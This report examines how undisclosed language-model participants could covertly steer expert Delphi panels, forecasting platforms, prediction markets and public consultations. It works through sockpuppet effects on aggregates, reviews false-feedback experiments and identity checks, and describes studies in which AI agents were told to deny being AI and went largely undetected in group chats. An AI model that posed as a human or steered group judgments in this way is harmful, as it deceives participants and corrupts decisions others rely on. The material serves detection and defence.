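# Can language model participants covertly steer expert panels and collective forecasts?

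## How many judgments become one, and where a false participant can act

Governments, companies and research organisations often need answers to questions that no measurement can yet settle, such as how soon a technology will arrive or how large a risk is. They commonly ask many people and combine the answers. Expert panels, forecasting platforms, prediction markets and public consultations all work this way, and other people act on the results. A result that is a single figure or verdict, such as a mean, a median or a market price, is called an aggregate.

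These institutions assume that the answers come from separate people. Language models, programs that write fluent text on request, make that assumption harder to defend because they can produce both answers and supporting arguments at little cost. A covert AI participant is an undisclosed language model that takes part in a group as if it were a person. It may serve as a sockpuppet, a false identity run by someone who already controls other identities or has a hidden interest in the result. Astroturfing is a campaign in which a central organiser uses many such identities to imitate independent public support. Whether these tactics can change a result unnoticed depends first on how each institution combines many judgments into one.

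### Four ways of collecting judgments

A Delphi study is a survey of experts in several rounds. The organisers choose a panel, send each member a questionnaire, show everyone a summary of the answers without names, called the group feedback, and ask the same questions again. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed the method in the early 1950s. Khodyakov (2023) notes that the consensus it produces often stands in for empirical evidence where none exists. In the experiments reported in Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969), the feedback consisted of the median, or middle answer, and the two quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Many studies add rationales, the written reasons that participants give for their ratings or forecasts. The group's answer is usually the median of the final round.

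In 1969 Dalkey estimated that there were well over a hundred recent or planned Delphi studies. Most were technological forecasts for industry, but public agencies also used the method to plan for education, health and transport. Delphi is still used for policy questions. RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*, from 2026, compares a Delphi panel with a forecasting crowd on China's efforts to build its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips.

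A forecasting platform collects probability estimates from a wider crowd, publishes an aggregate, and scores the estimates once the outcome is known. *Modernizing defense through crowdsourcing* lists Good Judgment Open, Metaculus and the United Kingdom's Cosmic Bazaar among the active examples, and notes that Delphi studies put less emphasis on rewarding individual accuracy. Anyone can sign up and forecast on Metaculus. Its aggregate, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and Metaculus' *FAQ* describes it as fairly insensitive to outliers.

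Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists policymakers, researchers, journalists and companies among the intended readers of these forecasts. How much they rely on the forecasts is less clear. RAND ran its own platform, now closed, whose crowd estimates informed its research and policy analysis. American intelligence agencies have funded much research on crowd forecasting but have found it difficult to build into their decisions, according to *Collaborative intelligence*.

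In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The Iowa Electronic Markets and Kalshi, for example, use real money. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 62 cents, people outside the market read the price as a forecast that the event has about a 62 percent chance of happening. Traders buy when they think the price is too low and sell when they think it is too high, and the price settles where buying and selling balance.

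In a public consultation, an authority invites anyone to comment on a proposed rule or plan. In the United States, a federal agency normally publishes a draft rule, accepts written comments for some weeks, and must consider them before issuing the final rule. Officials read and sort the comments and often report how many people were for and against, but no formula turns the comments into an outcome. In principle, a good argument counts for more than a large number of signatures, though an elected board may find a very lopsided count hard to ignore.

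### Two routes to the result

A false participant can affect the result directly, by adding its own answer to the pool. It can also affect the result through feedback, when real participants change their answers after seeing a summary that includes the false answer or reading a rationale that the false participant wrote. An organiser who identifies the false accounts can remove the direct effect completely by deleting their answers and recomputing the aggregate. But the real participants' revised answers remain, and it is hard to know what they would have answered otherwise.

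Delphi studies leave both routes open. The main barrier is recruitment, because the organisers handpick the panel. An operator would have to invent a convincing expert or persuade a real one to let a language model fill in the questionnaire. A false panelist who got in would have unusually good access to the others. Dalkey describes a typical procedure in which the organisers ask the people with the highest and lowest answers to write down their reasons, then edit those reasons and circulate them in the next round. A false panelist who gave an extreme answer would therefore be asked to argue for it.

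Forecasting platforms also leave both routes open, and they are much easier to join. On the direct route, recency weighting favours an operator who arrives late. Metaculus numbers the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and weights the *n*th in proportion to e^√n, where e is about 2.718, so that the aggregate responds quickly to news. If a hundred people have already forecast and thirteen newcomers then arrive, the newcomers hold about half of the total weight. Some platforms weight forecasters by their track record, which makes a new account less useful.

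As for the feedback route, the platforms encourage people to read one another's reasoning. Forecasters on RAND's platform wrote 183,752 rationales to accompany 200,901 forecasts, or more than nine for every ten. Metaculus asks forecasters to share their reasoning in comments so that others can learn from it and refine their estimates. But it hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not bias the later ones.

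Metaculus excludes bots from its aggregates by default. Its competition rules forbid people to enter under several identities and normally make bots ineligible for prizes, but let human entrants use AI tools if the final forecast reflects their own decision. These rules work well for bots that their owners declare, but an undeclared bot looks like any other new member until somebody detects it.

Prediction markets differ on the direct route because influence there depends on the amount of money staked, not the number of participants. Ten accounts with a hundred dollars each can push a price about as far as one account with a thousand, so sockpuppets gain their operator little beyond concealment, and moving the price costs money. The feedback route is fully open, however, because every trader sees the price before trading. A trader who thinks others know something may follow a price movement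 that an operator paid for. Persuasive comments beneath a market could also sway traders, at almost no cost.

The obvious way for a false participant to influence a public consultation is directly, by submitting comments that each add to the count. Feedback among participants matters less, because most consultations have a single round and few commenters return to revise, although some people read earlier comments before they write. The official is a more important reader than other commenters, and a well-written false rationale reaches the official without going through other participants.

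Anonymity complicates all of this, but Delphi's designers adopted it to protect panelists from pressure. Organisers report opinions without attributing them to individuals, as Dalkey (1968) explained in *Experiments in Group Prediction*. In face-to-face groups, Dalkey wrote, the person who talks most has a large influence on the group's opinion, but talking a lot has very little to do with knowing a lot. In one RAND experiment, groups using anonymous questionnaires came closer to the truth than discussion groups on 13 of 20 questions. That result was not statistically significant on its own, but it agreed with several others.

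Anonymity also protects an impostor. Experts in a small specialty tend to know each other, so they would be the first to question a colleague none of them had ever met. When panelists are anonymous to each other, only the organisers can question their identities. Forecasters who choose their own usernames are similarly hard for others to identify, and many authorities accept comments without establishing who sent them. Naming participants would help detect impostors, but it would also restore some of the pressure that anonymity was meant to remove.

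### Four false answers among twenty experts

The choice of aggregate affects how far false participants can move a panel's result. Suppose twenty experts estimate the probability of an event, and their answers run in steps of two from 21 percent to 59 percent. The mean and the median are both 40. An operator adds four sockpuppets to the panel, and each answers 90. The sum of the answers rises from 800 to 1,160, which divided by 24 gives a mean of 48.3. The median rises only to 44, halfway between the twelfth and thirteenth answers, which are now 43 and 45.

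The median does better here because it depends on the order of the answers, not on how far away the extreme ones are. In this panel each additional high answer raises it by one point, and false participants would have to match the experts in number to push it beyond the experts' range. But if the four sockpuppets had answered 50, well inside that range, the median would still have risen to 44, while the mean would have reached only 41.7. An operator who faces a median therefore gains nothing from exaggeration and can choose answers that attract no attention. The median is also easier to move when the panel is divided. If ten experts say 20 and ten say 60, the median is 40, and a single sockpuppet answering 60 or more moves it to 60.

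So far the sockpuppets have acted only on the direct route. Suppose the organisers now show the panel the group figure, and every expert moves 30 percent of the way towards it, a share assumed for illustration. If the organisers report the median of 44, the two middle experts, who said 39 and 41, move to 40.5 and 41.9, and the one who said 59 moves to 54.5. The experts' own median becomes 41.2, and it stays there even if the organisers then discover and remove the sockpuppets. If the organisers report the mean of 48.3 instead, the experts' own mean becomes 42.5.

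These shifts come entirely from the sockpuppets. In an honest panel, moving everyone 30 percent closer to the group figure would narrow the spread and leave the mean and median at 40. Dalkey noted that convergence cannot shift the median unless some respondents cross it. False answers move the figure on the feedback sheet away from the middle of the experts' own answers, so experts who were just below 44 or just below 48.3 now move up.

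The panel would have little chance of spotting this. Without the sockpuppets, the feedback would have shown a median of 40 with quartiles at 30 and 50. With them, it shows a median of 44 with quartiles at 32 and 56, which looks like ordinary disagreement among experts and doesn't reveal the cluster at 90. If the organisers also ask everyone in the top quarter for reasons, four of the six participants they ask will be sockpuppets.

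Repeating the procedure makes the difference between the two rules much larger. The table assumes that the sockpuppets answer 90 in every round and that the experts always move 30 percent of the way to the latest figure.

| Rounds of feedback | Experts' own median, if they see the median | Experts' own mean, if they see the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 41.2 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 42.0 | 44.9 |
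| 3 | 42.6 | 47.1 |
| 10 | 43.9 | 60.1 |
| Limit | 44 | 90 |

Under the median rule, the target stays at 44 in every round, because the two middle answers, 43 and 45, both belong to experts and move towards 44 from opposite sides. The experts' own median starts 4 points below the target and closes 30 percent of the remaining distance each round, so after *t* rounds it is 44 − 4 × 0.7^t.

Under the mean rule, the panel's mean rises as the experts move towards it. Sockpuppets make up 4 of the 24 members, so the panel's mean is always above the experts' mean by one sixth of the gap between the experts and 90. Each round, the experts move 30 percent of the way to the panel's mean, which closes 5 percent of their gap to 90, and the organisers then calculate a new, higher mean. After *t* rounds the experts' mean is 90 − 50 × 0.95^t, so it keeps rising towards 90, the sockpuppets' figure. A Delphi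 study with three or four rounds would stop well short of 90. A platform where people see the current figure and revise for months is closer to the conditions in the lower rows of the table.

*Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general version of this result. It shows that when people in a connected finite network repeatedly replace their opinion with the average of their neighbours' opinions, a single "bot" that never changes its opinion eventually brings everyone else to it. As a remedy, the paper proposes that people move only until they are within a small tolerance of their neighbours' average, and it proves that a bot's influence then fades beyond a certain distance in the network. That proof applies to large networks where each person sees only a limited number of others. It gives no such assurance for a panel where everyone receives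 the same summary, because every member is then close to the bot.

Real people may be less easily led than the averaging model implies. Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* that, under averaging, an opinion pulls harder the further it is from a person's own, which seems a poor description of how anyone treats an outlandish view. They used data from online experiments in which groups of six anonymous participants counted dots or judged proportions of colour in images, saw all six answers, and answered again. Assuming that people adopt the group median rather than the group average cut the typical prediction error by 46 percent for counting and 50 percent for proportions. This suggests that people who can see every answer discount a distant cluster on their own, but they cannot do so when the organisers have already averaged the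 answers. However, the participants were making quick guesses about pictures, and nobody was giving them reasons to believe the outlier.

The example's 30 percent is within a plausible range. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved their estimates 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. A false participant with an impressive biography might therefore shift estimates more than the example assumes, although a statistic from an anonymous group differs from advice from a known adviser.

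The less realistic part of the assumption is that everyone moves by the same percentage. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) models each person's second estimate as a weighted average of their first estimate and the group median, with the weight depending on confidence. In a group of ten, someone who believes that seven others will do worse moves 30 percent of the way towards the median, and someone who believes that only two will do worse moves 80 percent. Dalkey found similar unevenness in the RAND data. Some respondents did not move at all, and they tended to be nearer the median and more accurate than the rest. Among those who changed, some went straight to the nearest quartile. Estimates also moved towards the true answer, though much less strongly than towards the median. That movement could limit the damage from a false participant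 where panelists have real knowledge of the question. Experiments that gave Delphi panels falsified group results test more directly how far people follow the group.

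## Delphi panels shown falsified group results

One of the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology* (Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, 1975), took place in a classroom exercise where 21 people set priorities for a hypothetical transport project. They proposed 77 objectives, which the organisers sorted into nine goals. They then rated the importance of each goal on a nine-point scale over four rounds. Between rounds they saw a chart of everyone's ratings and the mean.

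After round one, the organisers showed the panel a false chart for one goal, keeping construction and operating costs low, with a mean much lower than the real one. They chose this goal because it was important and the panel already largely agreed about it, so they expected the false chart to surprise most panellists. The chart came with no written comments.

In round two, some panellists moved their ratings away from the true mean and towards the false one. The organisers then showed the panel its real round-two ratings, and in round three the distribution was similar to the initial one but slightly lower. It remained lower in round four, five days later.

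Scheibe and colleagues reasoned that people who saw the false chart could ignore it, rate the goal higher than they really wished in order to pull the mean back up, or move towards the group. The shift in round two showed that enough of them had moved towards the group to change the distribution. The return happened because the round-two ratings, though lower than the panel's real first ratings, were higher than the false ones. The group therefore appeared to be moving towards the panelists' original view, and they could go back to it without being far from everyone else.

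This account fits the ratings, but the experiment had no control panel that saw honest charts for the same goal. That matters most for the small lasting drop, which could be ordinary drift between rounds. On another goal, where the feedback was honest, the distribution of ratings changed between rounds one and two by the equivalent of six people in 21 switching ratings.

A questionnaire at the end of the exercise suggests another reason why the ratings might have moved back. The people who had conformed most to the majority tended to be the least satisfied with the process. Scheibe and colleagues suspected that some panelists give in "only on paper" and keep their original opinion. The difference matters to anyone who expects the panelists to stand by the result, though perhaps not to an operator who wants a particular figure in the final report.

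### When the false feedback continues

A doctoral experiment in 1977 had a better control. Two groups of thirty United States Air Force officers, all studying for an MBA, took part in a Delphi exercise on thirty factual statements. One group received false statistics on fifteen of the statements and the other group on the remaining fifteen, so each statement had a deceived group and a comparison group. Other officers did a similar exercise on questions of value. The false statistics were highly successful in moving the panels to the response the experimenter wanted, and became more so with further rounds.

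In Tolon's (2005) master's thesis, *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, panelists estimated the areas of irregular shapes. All of them knew more than enough mathematics to reach a reasonable answer alone, but most still tended to move towards an invented group response. Repetition strengthened the effect here too. Tolon concluded that expertise in the subject is not enough to make someone a good Delphi panelist.

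People in all three experiments moved towards a group opinion that did not exist, whether the question concerned values, facts or shapes on a page. The results seem to conflict on what further rounds do, most likely because the experiments were designed differently. Scheibe and colleagues showed participants false results once and true results afterwards, while the two later experiments appear to have continued the deception. A false target that stays in place can pull people a little further each round, as it did in the worked example of twenty experts.

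The later experiments are normally the closer match for a covert participant, whose answers stay in the pool every round until somebody removes them. The 1975 experiment is a better guide to what happens after removal. It suggests that organisers who discover sockpuppets should remove them, show the panel a summary without their answers and ask again, because honest feedback may undo much of the damage. It is unknown how much it would undo after several rounds of false feedback.

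The findings on confidence conflict. Among the Air Force officers, those who received false statistics became less confident overall, whatever their confidence at the start. Tolon's participants mostly became more confident over the rounds. The tasks and panels differed, so there is no obvious way to decide between the two results. An organiser therefore can't rely on falling confidence as a warning of false feedback. If Tolon's result is more typical, a deceived panel will appear increasingly confident, which organisers could easily mistake for a sign that the process is working.

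Scheibe and colleagues also found no significant relation between the share of answers a person had marked as highly confident and how much that person's ratings changed. This result fits poorly with models such as the one by Gürçay and colleagues, in which less confident people give the group more weight, although a panel of 21 could easily miss a moderate relation.

### How people respond to honest feedback

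Panels with genuine feedback give a baseline. Khodyakov and Chen, in *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels*, analysed two online panels that held a discussion between two rounds of rating. The 55 participants answered 38 questions, and in 1,846 cases the same person rated the same question twice. The rating changed in 47 percent of these cases, moving closer to the group median in 28 percent and further away in 19 percent.

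So about four in ten changes went against the group. Even the 28 percent is hard to interpret as a measure of influence. Somebody who gave an extreme rating on a whim will tend to give a more moderate one the second time, with or without feedback. On the other hand, a panelist whose first rating was at the median can only move away from it. False feedback avoids much of this difficulty because it puts the supposed group opinion where panelists would otherwise have no reason to move.

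The panels that Khodyakov and Chen studied also exchanged arguments, and measures of how actively people took part in the discussion predicted whether they changed their ratings and in which direction. The false-feedback experiments leave open how much the arguments matter and how much the group results do.

In a real Delphi study, Meijering and Tobi (2016), *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, gave some experts summary statistics and rationales, and gave others rationales alone. Opinions changed to a similar degree in both groups. In one section of the questionnaire, agreement fell among the experts who saw only rationales, which suggests that showing a panel reasons without the majority view can reduce agreement.

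Factual information seems to influence people more than group results alone. In an experiment with 20 general knowledge questions, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, added a relevant fact to the usual median and quartiles. People changed more answers, and accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount. The fact was true, so the experiment doesn't estimate the effect of a plausible falsehood, which a false participant could supply in a rationale.

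### Whether people change for good reasons

Delphi's defenders hope that people who are wrong will recognise the better argument and change their answers, while people who are right will keep theirs. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tested this with 252 people recruited online. Participants each answered ten yes-or-no questions about near-future events, giving a reason and a confidence level. They then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with rationales, and could revise their own.

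The researchers had arranged the other answers in advance, using material from 30 earlier participants. Whatever a person answered, two thirds of the answers shown to them were the opposite. The group result was therefore also falsified in a sense, although the arguments came from real people. This experiment is closer to a sockpuppet attack than the older ones because the apparent majority came with reasons.

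It changed few minds. Even in the most responsive condition, participants reversed only slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the better were about as common as changes for the worse. Initial confidence again made no detectable difference to how often participants changed their answers, but those who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking did so more often.

Some participants saw three different arguments on each side, and others saw versions of one argument repeated. Answers changed no more often overall with the varied arguments, though the effect of group size differed somewhat between the two conditions. An operator with a language model could easily write either kind, but this evidence suggests that variety alone would add little influence.

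Two features of the experiment limit what the low figure shows about resistance in general. First, participants answered yes or no, so a person whose estimate fell from 80 to 60 percent would still have answered yes. In a Delphi study that collects percentages, the same person would have moved the mean. Second, every participant saw rationales, so the experiment cannot show what the same majority would have done without them.

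Bad arguments backed by a majority persuaded about as many people to switch as good ones did. But most people had started with the correct answer on eight of the ten questions, and they were evenly split on the other two, so those who started out wrong must have been somewhat more willing to switch. The rationales may have helped a little, or the people who were wrong may have been less attached to their answers.

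### What the organisers could do that a sockpuppet cannot

In the older experiments, the organiser falsified the group result and could report any figure. A sockpuppet controls only its own answers and rationales, and in the earlier example four of them moved a panel's median by just 4 points. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a shifted group figure, but they do not test whether a few false participants could shift it that far. Where organisers report a median and the panel is not sharply divided, false participants will usually shift the reported figure much less than these experimenters did.

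The three older experiments tested invented ratings and statistics, but not invented reasons, which a sockpuppet could also supply. Panels often see the reasons behind extreme answers, sometimes unedited. *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-Face Discussion* (Brockhoff, 1975) describes a study of bank employees in the German city of Kiel. Computer terminals showed the whole panel the arguments of anyone whose answer fell outside the quartiles, unsigned and in that person's own words. A language model on such a panel could address every other member directly each time it gave an outlying answer.

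The three older experiments therefore probably exaggerate what a few false participants could do through statistics, and they did not measure the effect of false rationales. Bolger and colleagues came closest to measuring it, but they tested short reasons from ordinary survey participants, not arguments that a model had written to persuade.

### Language models as declared panelists

Researchers have already put language models on Delphi panels openly. In Bertolotti and Mari's *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played all the experts and the organiser. A program randomly chose each expert's nationality, education, type and field of experience, and specialism, and put them into the model's instructions. The simulated panel worked through five rounds of open questions and ratings.

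The paper presents this as a way to explore the future without tiring out experts. It also shows that it takes little work to create imaginary specialists who stay in role for a whole study. Giving one a verifiable career would be much harder.

*How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* gave Llama 3 and two versions of ChatGPT the 180 questions from an existing Delphi study on the future of AI in pathology. The models ran at three settings of "temperature", which controls how much their answers vary. Every combination of model and temperature reached consensus on a larger share of the questions than the human experts had. But repeated answers from one model come from the same training, so their agreement is much less informative than agreement among people who learned different things in different places. For the same reason, several undeclared accounts running on one model could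 make a real panel seem closer to consensus than it is, even if their operator wasn't aiming for a particular result.

Some panels also combine language models with human experts. Nello and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, describe earlier work by Perez Gálvez and colleagues that treated the models as active participants. Those panels reached agreement faster, and their designers called for careful governance and transparency.

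Nello and colleagues used AI to revise the statements that panelists rated. They divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two groups of 25, and asked both groups to rate 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. A statement passed if at least 75 percent agreed with it. For one group, human reviewers rewrote the statements that had failed. For the other, an AI system read the panel's comments, retrieved evidence and drafted new wording, which two researchers checked before it went to the panelists. The panelists knew that the study had a human arm and an AI arm, but did not know which one they were in.

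The number of statements that passed rose from 20 to 26 in the human arm and from 13 to 24 in the AI arm. The AI arm gained more in large part because it had 15 failed statements to repair, while the human arm had only 8. The reviewers needed to make only four minor edits to the AI's wording.

This study comes closest of these to hidden influence, since half the panelists rated text that AI had drafted and could not be sure that it had. But it does not show that the AI changed anyone's mind. When an organiser rewrites a statement to meet objections, people can agree with the new version without changing their views. The result does point to a way of influencing a panel without joining it, because whoever drafts the statements, human or machine, decides what the panel can agree on.

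### Covert cases and identity checks

Searches of PubMed, the main database of medical research, find no Delphi study that reports a covert AI panelist. This is weak evidence that none has taken part, because PubMed omits many Delphi studies in business, defence and technology, and researchers could not report a covert panelist they never noticed.

The nearest documented case is a survey, not a Delphi study. *Unique and shared partner priorities for supporting engagement in knowledge mobilization* asked people involved in children's pain research to rank what would help them take part in putting research into practice. The researchers removed 486 responses as fraudulent and attributed most of them to AI or bots. They had looked for shared internet addresses, illogical or inconsistent answers, and completion times under ten minutes. These signs justify discarding a response, but they cannot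 show whether a language model, a simpler program or a careless person produced it. There is also no indication that anyone was trying to steer the ranking.

A Delphi study's exposure to fake participants depends mainly on how its organisers recruit, which varies widely. At the strict end, *Expert consensus on passive heating interventions to promote skeletal muscle strength* accepted only people with at least three peer-reviewed publications on the subject, so an invented person would need a publication record to take part. The organisers found experts through the research literature, invited them by email and did not pay them. Eleven completed the first round.

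*A Core Outcome Set to Guide Future Research*, a Delphi study on a rare complication of pregnancy, had good reason to recruit openly. Its organisers wanted patients as well as specialists from around the world, so they advertised with QR codes, web links and a social media campaign. Other panels are less open. *Best practices and challenges in executing large scale pilots for eHealth deployment* began with 67 invitations and encouraged the recipients to pass them on. The published table lists one of the 23 people who joined as anonymous, with no organisation or project.

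Routine administration gives limited protection. In *Resolving Challenges in HIV Cure–Related Research*, organisers emailed each panelist a survey link and an individual ID. The ID helps match a person's answers across rounds but does not show who typed them. In *Defining and measuring multimorbidity in primary care in Singapore*, just one member of the research team knew who the panelists were. This protected anonymity well but left only one person able to compare a suspicious set of answers with the panelist's name.

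Some organisers now plan for fraud. *Developing a set of key principles for care planning*, the protocol for a Delphi study on care homes for older people, rules out recruitment through social media. The researchers also ask invitees not to post the invitation there. Panelists must pass an automated test for bots, answer questions about their eligibility and type a sentence declaring that they are answering honestly. At least two members of the research group then review the completed surveys for inconsistencies and other warning signs.

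The ban on social media is probably the most useful of these measures. *Flagged for Fraud* describes a survey that Pozzar and colleagues advertised for American adults with ovarian cancer. Within seven hours of its promotion on social media, they had 576 responses, and 271 of the respondents said they were eligible. All 271 turned out to be fraudulent or suspicious. A language model could easily meet the requirements to copy out a declaration of honesty and give consistent answers.

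Stronger checks match the participant to a record that someone else keeps. In the surveys of Australian doctors and nurses described in *Exploring Methods to Mitigate Fraud in Web-Based Surveys*, researchers compared each name and practice postcode with the national register of health practitioners. Of the 5,598 people or programs that started the surveys, 2,547 either dropped out or could not be verified. Because that figure includes dropouts, it is not a count of impostors. *Assessment of Fraud Deterrence and Detection Procedures* suggests a video call before the survey, during which participants can show proof of identity. It also recounts an earlier study in which researchers asked everyone behind a suspicious entry to telephone them, and nobody did.

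Organizers of a Delphi panel of twenty could hold a short video call with every member, which would be impractical in an open survey of thousands. Calling members and checking their names against a publication list or professional register would stop most invented experts, but it would not stop a real expert from letting a language model choose the ratings and write the reasons.

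## Undisclosed AI teammates in small groups

If a language model gets past the organisers of a panel, the other members might still notice it. In a Delphi panel, they see little more than a summary and a few written reasons. Noticing it should be easier in a live conversation, where people can ask questions and see how others respond. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* by adding AI agents, language models that a program lets act on their own, to small groups as ordinary teammates.

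### Ten minutes with an unknown teammate

The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, a paid research website, and put them into three-member text chats. Groups had three people, two people and one AI agent, or one person and two agents. Each group spent ten minutes on one of three tasks: ranking twelve items by their value for surviving a plane crash in a frozen forest, deciding whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, or inventing a film plot. People and agents all appeared under the names Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Participants expected to work with other participants, and the researchers did not tell them beforehand about the AI agents.

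The agents had no special training and followed written instructions to send short, casual messages with some spelling mistakes and to deny being an AI if asked. Supportive agents praised ideas and built agreement, while contrarian agents questioned suggestions and disrupted consensus. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted a message half the time, so its messages arrived at irregular intervals.

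Afterwards, 786 participants judged whether each of their two teammates was human or AI, or said they were not sure. They correctly identified AI teammates as AI 31.7 percent of the time and mistook human teammates for AI 27.6 percent of the time. They judged AI teammates to be human more than half the time.

The first percentage alone says little about skill, because a person who called everybody AI would catch every agent. The researchers therefore used d-prime, a measure that sets correct detections (hits) against false alarms:

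d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. The two positions are −0.476 and −0.593, and the difference between them, d-prime, is 0.117. A d-prime of 0 means no ability to tell agents from humans, and somebody who labelled 69 percent of agents and 31 percent of humans as AI would score about 1. At 0.117, a person who favoured neither answer would be right about 52 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so the participants may have had a slight ability or none.

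People with more knowledge of AI or more education were no better at detecting AI teammates. Yan and colleagues conclude that detection was uniformly poor, but each participant judged only two teammates, far too few to identify anyone who was unusually good at it.

On seven-point scales, participants rated AI teammates slightly less human than the real people (5.10 against 5.40) and slightly less trustworthy (5.22 against 5.47). The contrarian agents accounted for the lower trust rating. Supportive agents averaged 5.57, slightly above the human teammates, so an agreeable agent seems able to earn about as much trust as a person.

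In participants' written explanations, "fast" was the word that most distinguished correct identifications of an AI. It was also the most distinctive word when people mistook a human for an AI. Across all judgments, people leaned towards "AI" when a teammate replied quickly and towards "human" when the teammate's style was chatty.

Both habits misled them. In groups with two people and one agent, reply speed did not reliably distinguish the agent from the people. A chatty style was the strongest sign of an agent, probably because the agents had been told to write that way. The agents also used fewer small grammatical words such as "the" and "of", a more varied vocabulary and more positive language.

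A statistical classifier using ten features of this kind identified the agents far better than the participants did. The researchers took 149 groups with one agent each, trained the classifier on some and tested it on others. It ranked a randomly chosen agent as more likely to be AI than a randomly chosen person 98.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When it had to pick the agent out of each group of three, it was right 95.3 percent of the time, and leaving out the reply times made almost no difference.

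The comparison somewhat favours the classifier. It was trained on labelled conversations with agents that followed the same instructions, and in the picking test every group contained exactly one agent. The participants had neither advantage, nor would an organiser facing an unknown operator, whether using a purpose-built classifier or a general one. These agents left traces that people overlooked, but agents with other instructions might leave different traces.

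### Whether the agents changed the answers

The 2026 paper gives no results for the answers that the groups reached. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives results for individual answers, since participants did their task alone before the chat and alone again afterwards. The two papers evidently describe the same experiment, because both report 905 recruits with identical breakdowns by age, region and education.

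The agents generally made no significant difference to how much those answers improved. The exception was the survival task, where the researchers could compare each ranking with an expert solution. On that task, people in groups with one contrarian agent improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups, and people in groups with two supportive agents improved by about 0.62 standard deviations more.

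This was not a test of steering, however, because the agents had to keep up a certain manner but had no particular answer to promote. On the self-driving car question, raters scored the quality of people's reasoning, so someone who switched from saving the pedestrians to saving the passenger would have scored the same if both arguments were equally good. The published analyses do not measure such switches, which are what an operator trying to steer the group would care about.

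The agents had clearer effects on the conversation. People felt less safe speaking up when their group included a contrarian agent, and raters who did not know which groups contained agents judged the discussion to be worse. A supportive agent improved the discussion when it was grouped with two people. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, a study of 224 university students who invented film plots. Undisclosed contrarian agents brought more challenge into the discussion and left students less satisfied and feeling less safe, without improving their creative work. A disagreeable covert participant might therefore make other members less willing to contribute, which would matter most on panels that hold a live discussion.

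Experiments with AI facilitators measure the group's decision itself, and their results conflict. In the two experiments below, each member held part of the information, so the group had to pool it to find the best option. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) studied 281 live groups and found that a facilitator based on OpenAI's GPT-4o got members to share more information but did not significantly affect the final choice. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), facilitators that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate raised the share of groups agreeing on the best job candidate from 32.6 to 56.5 percent. So a language model can change a group's decision, at least when it is helping the group towards the right answer. None of these experiments tested a covert agent arguing for a wrong answer.

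### What happens as the share of agents grows

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) let people and agents influence each other for much longer, and varied the number of agents. In their game, 24 players described the same abstract figure made of simple geometric pieces in each of 40 rounds. A program paired the players at random. Each player wrote one sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Players earned more when the sentences were more similar. The human players came from Chinese universities. They knew that any partner might be an AI, but not whether there were any agents in the game or how many.

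The researchers measured agreement by the average similarity of the players' descriptions in the last round. They also measured how far people had moved towards the agents' opening descriptions, and how far agents had moved towards the people's.

| Share of agents | Agents and people | Final agreement | Compared with no agents | Who moved further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 and 24 | 0.695 | | |
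| 12.5% | 3 and 21 | 0.75 | 8% higher | Agents, though not significantly |
| 33.3% | 8 and 16 | 0.534 | 23% lower | People |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 | 15% lower | People |
| 75% | 18 and 6 | 0.725 | 4% higher | People |

Chen and colleagues see three patterns. A few agents adapt to the people and help them agree. When agents hold between a third and half of the seats, two ways of describing the figure compete and neither side adapts fully, so agreement falls. When agents hold three quarters of the seats, agreement rises again, but the group adopts the agents' way of describing the figure. The group with three agents settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen settled on "triangle" and "square". The six people in the group with eighteen agents converged on its final description, but they agreed with it less than people in groups with few agents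 agreed with theirs.

There was only one group for each share of agents, which weakens the evidence considerably. The statistical tests compare the players within those groups, but players who spend 40 rounds copying one another are not independent. Another all-human group might have reached a quite different level of agreement. The three patterns are plausible, but the percentages at which one changes to the next could easily shift if the experiment were repeated.

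In the paper, agents held a third of the seats and scored 60.7 percent for their contribution to the final words, a figure adjusted for their share of the seats. For each word that appeared in all of the last five rounds, the researchers counted how often agents and people used it soon after it first appeared. They divided each count by that side's share of the seats, then calculated the agents' part of the total. A score of 50 percent would mean equal use per head. At 60.7 percent, the average agent used the surviving words about one and a half times as often as the average person in those early rounds. Without the adjustment, the agents' part would be roughly 44 percent, still well above a third.

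The agents had this influence for two reasons. They all ran on the same model, so their descriptions were very similar before the game began, and a person kept getting the same words from different partners. They also changed their wording less than people did, especially in the early rounds. Several accounts running on one model would have the same advantage on a real panel, even without coordinating.

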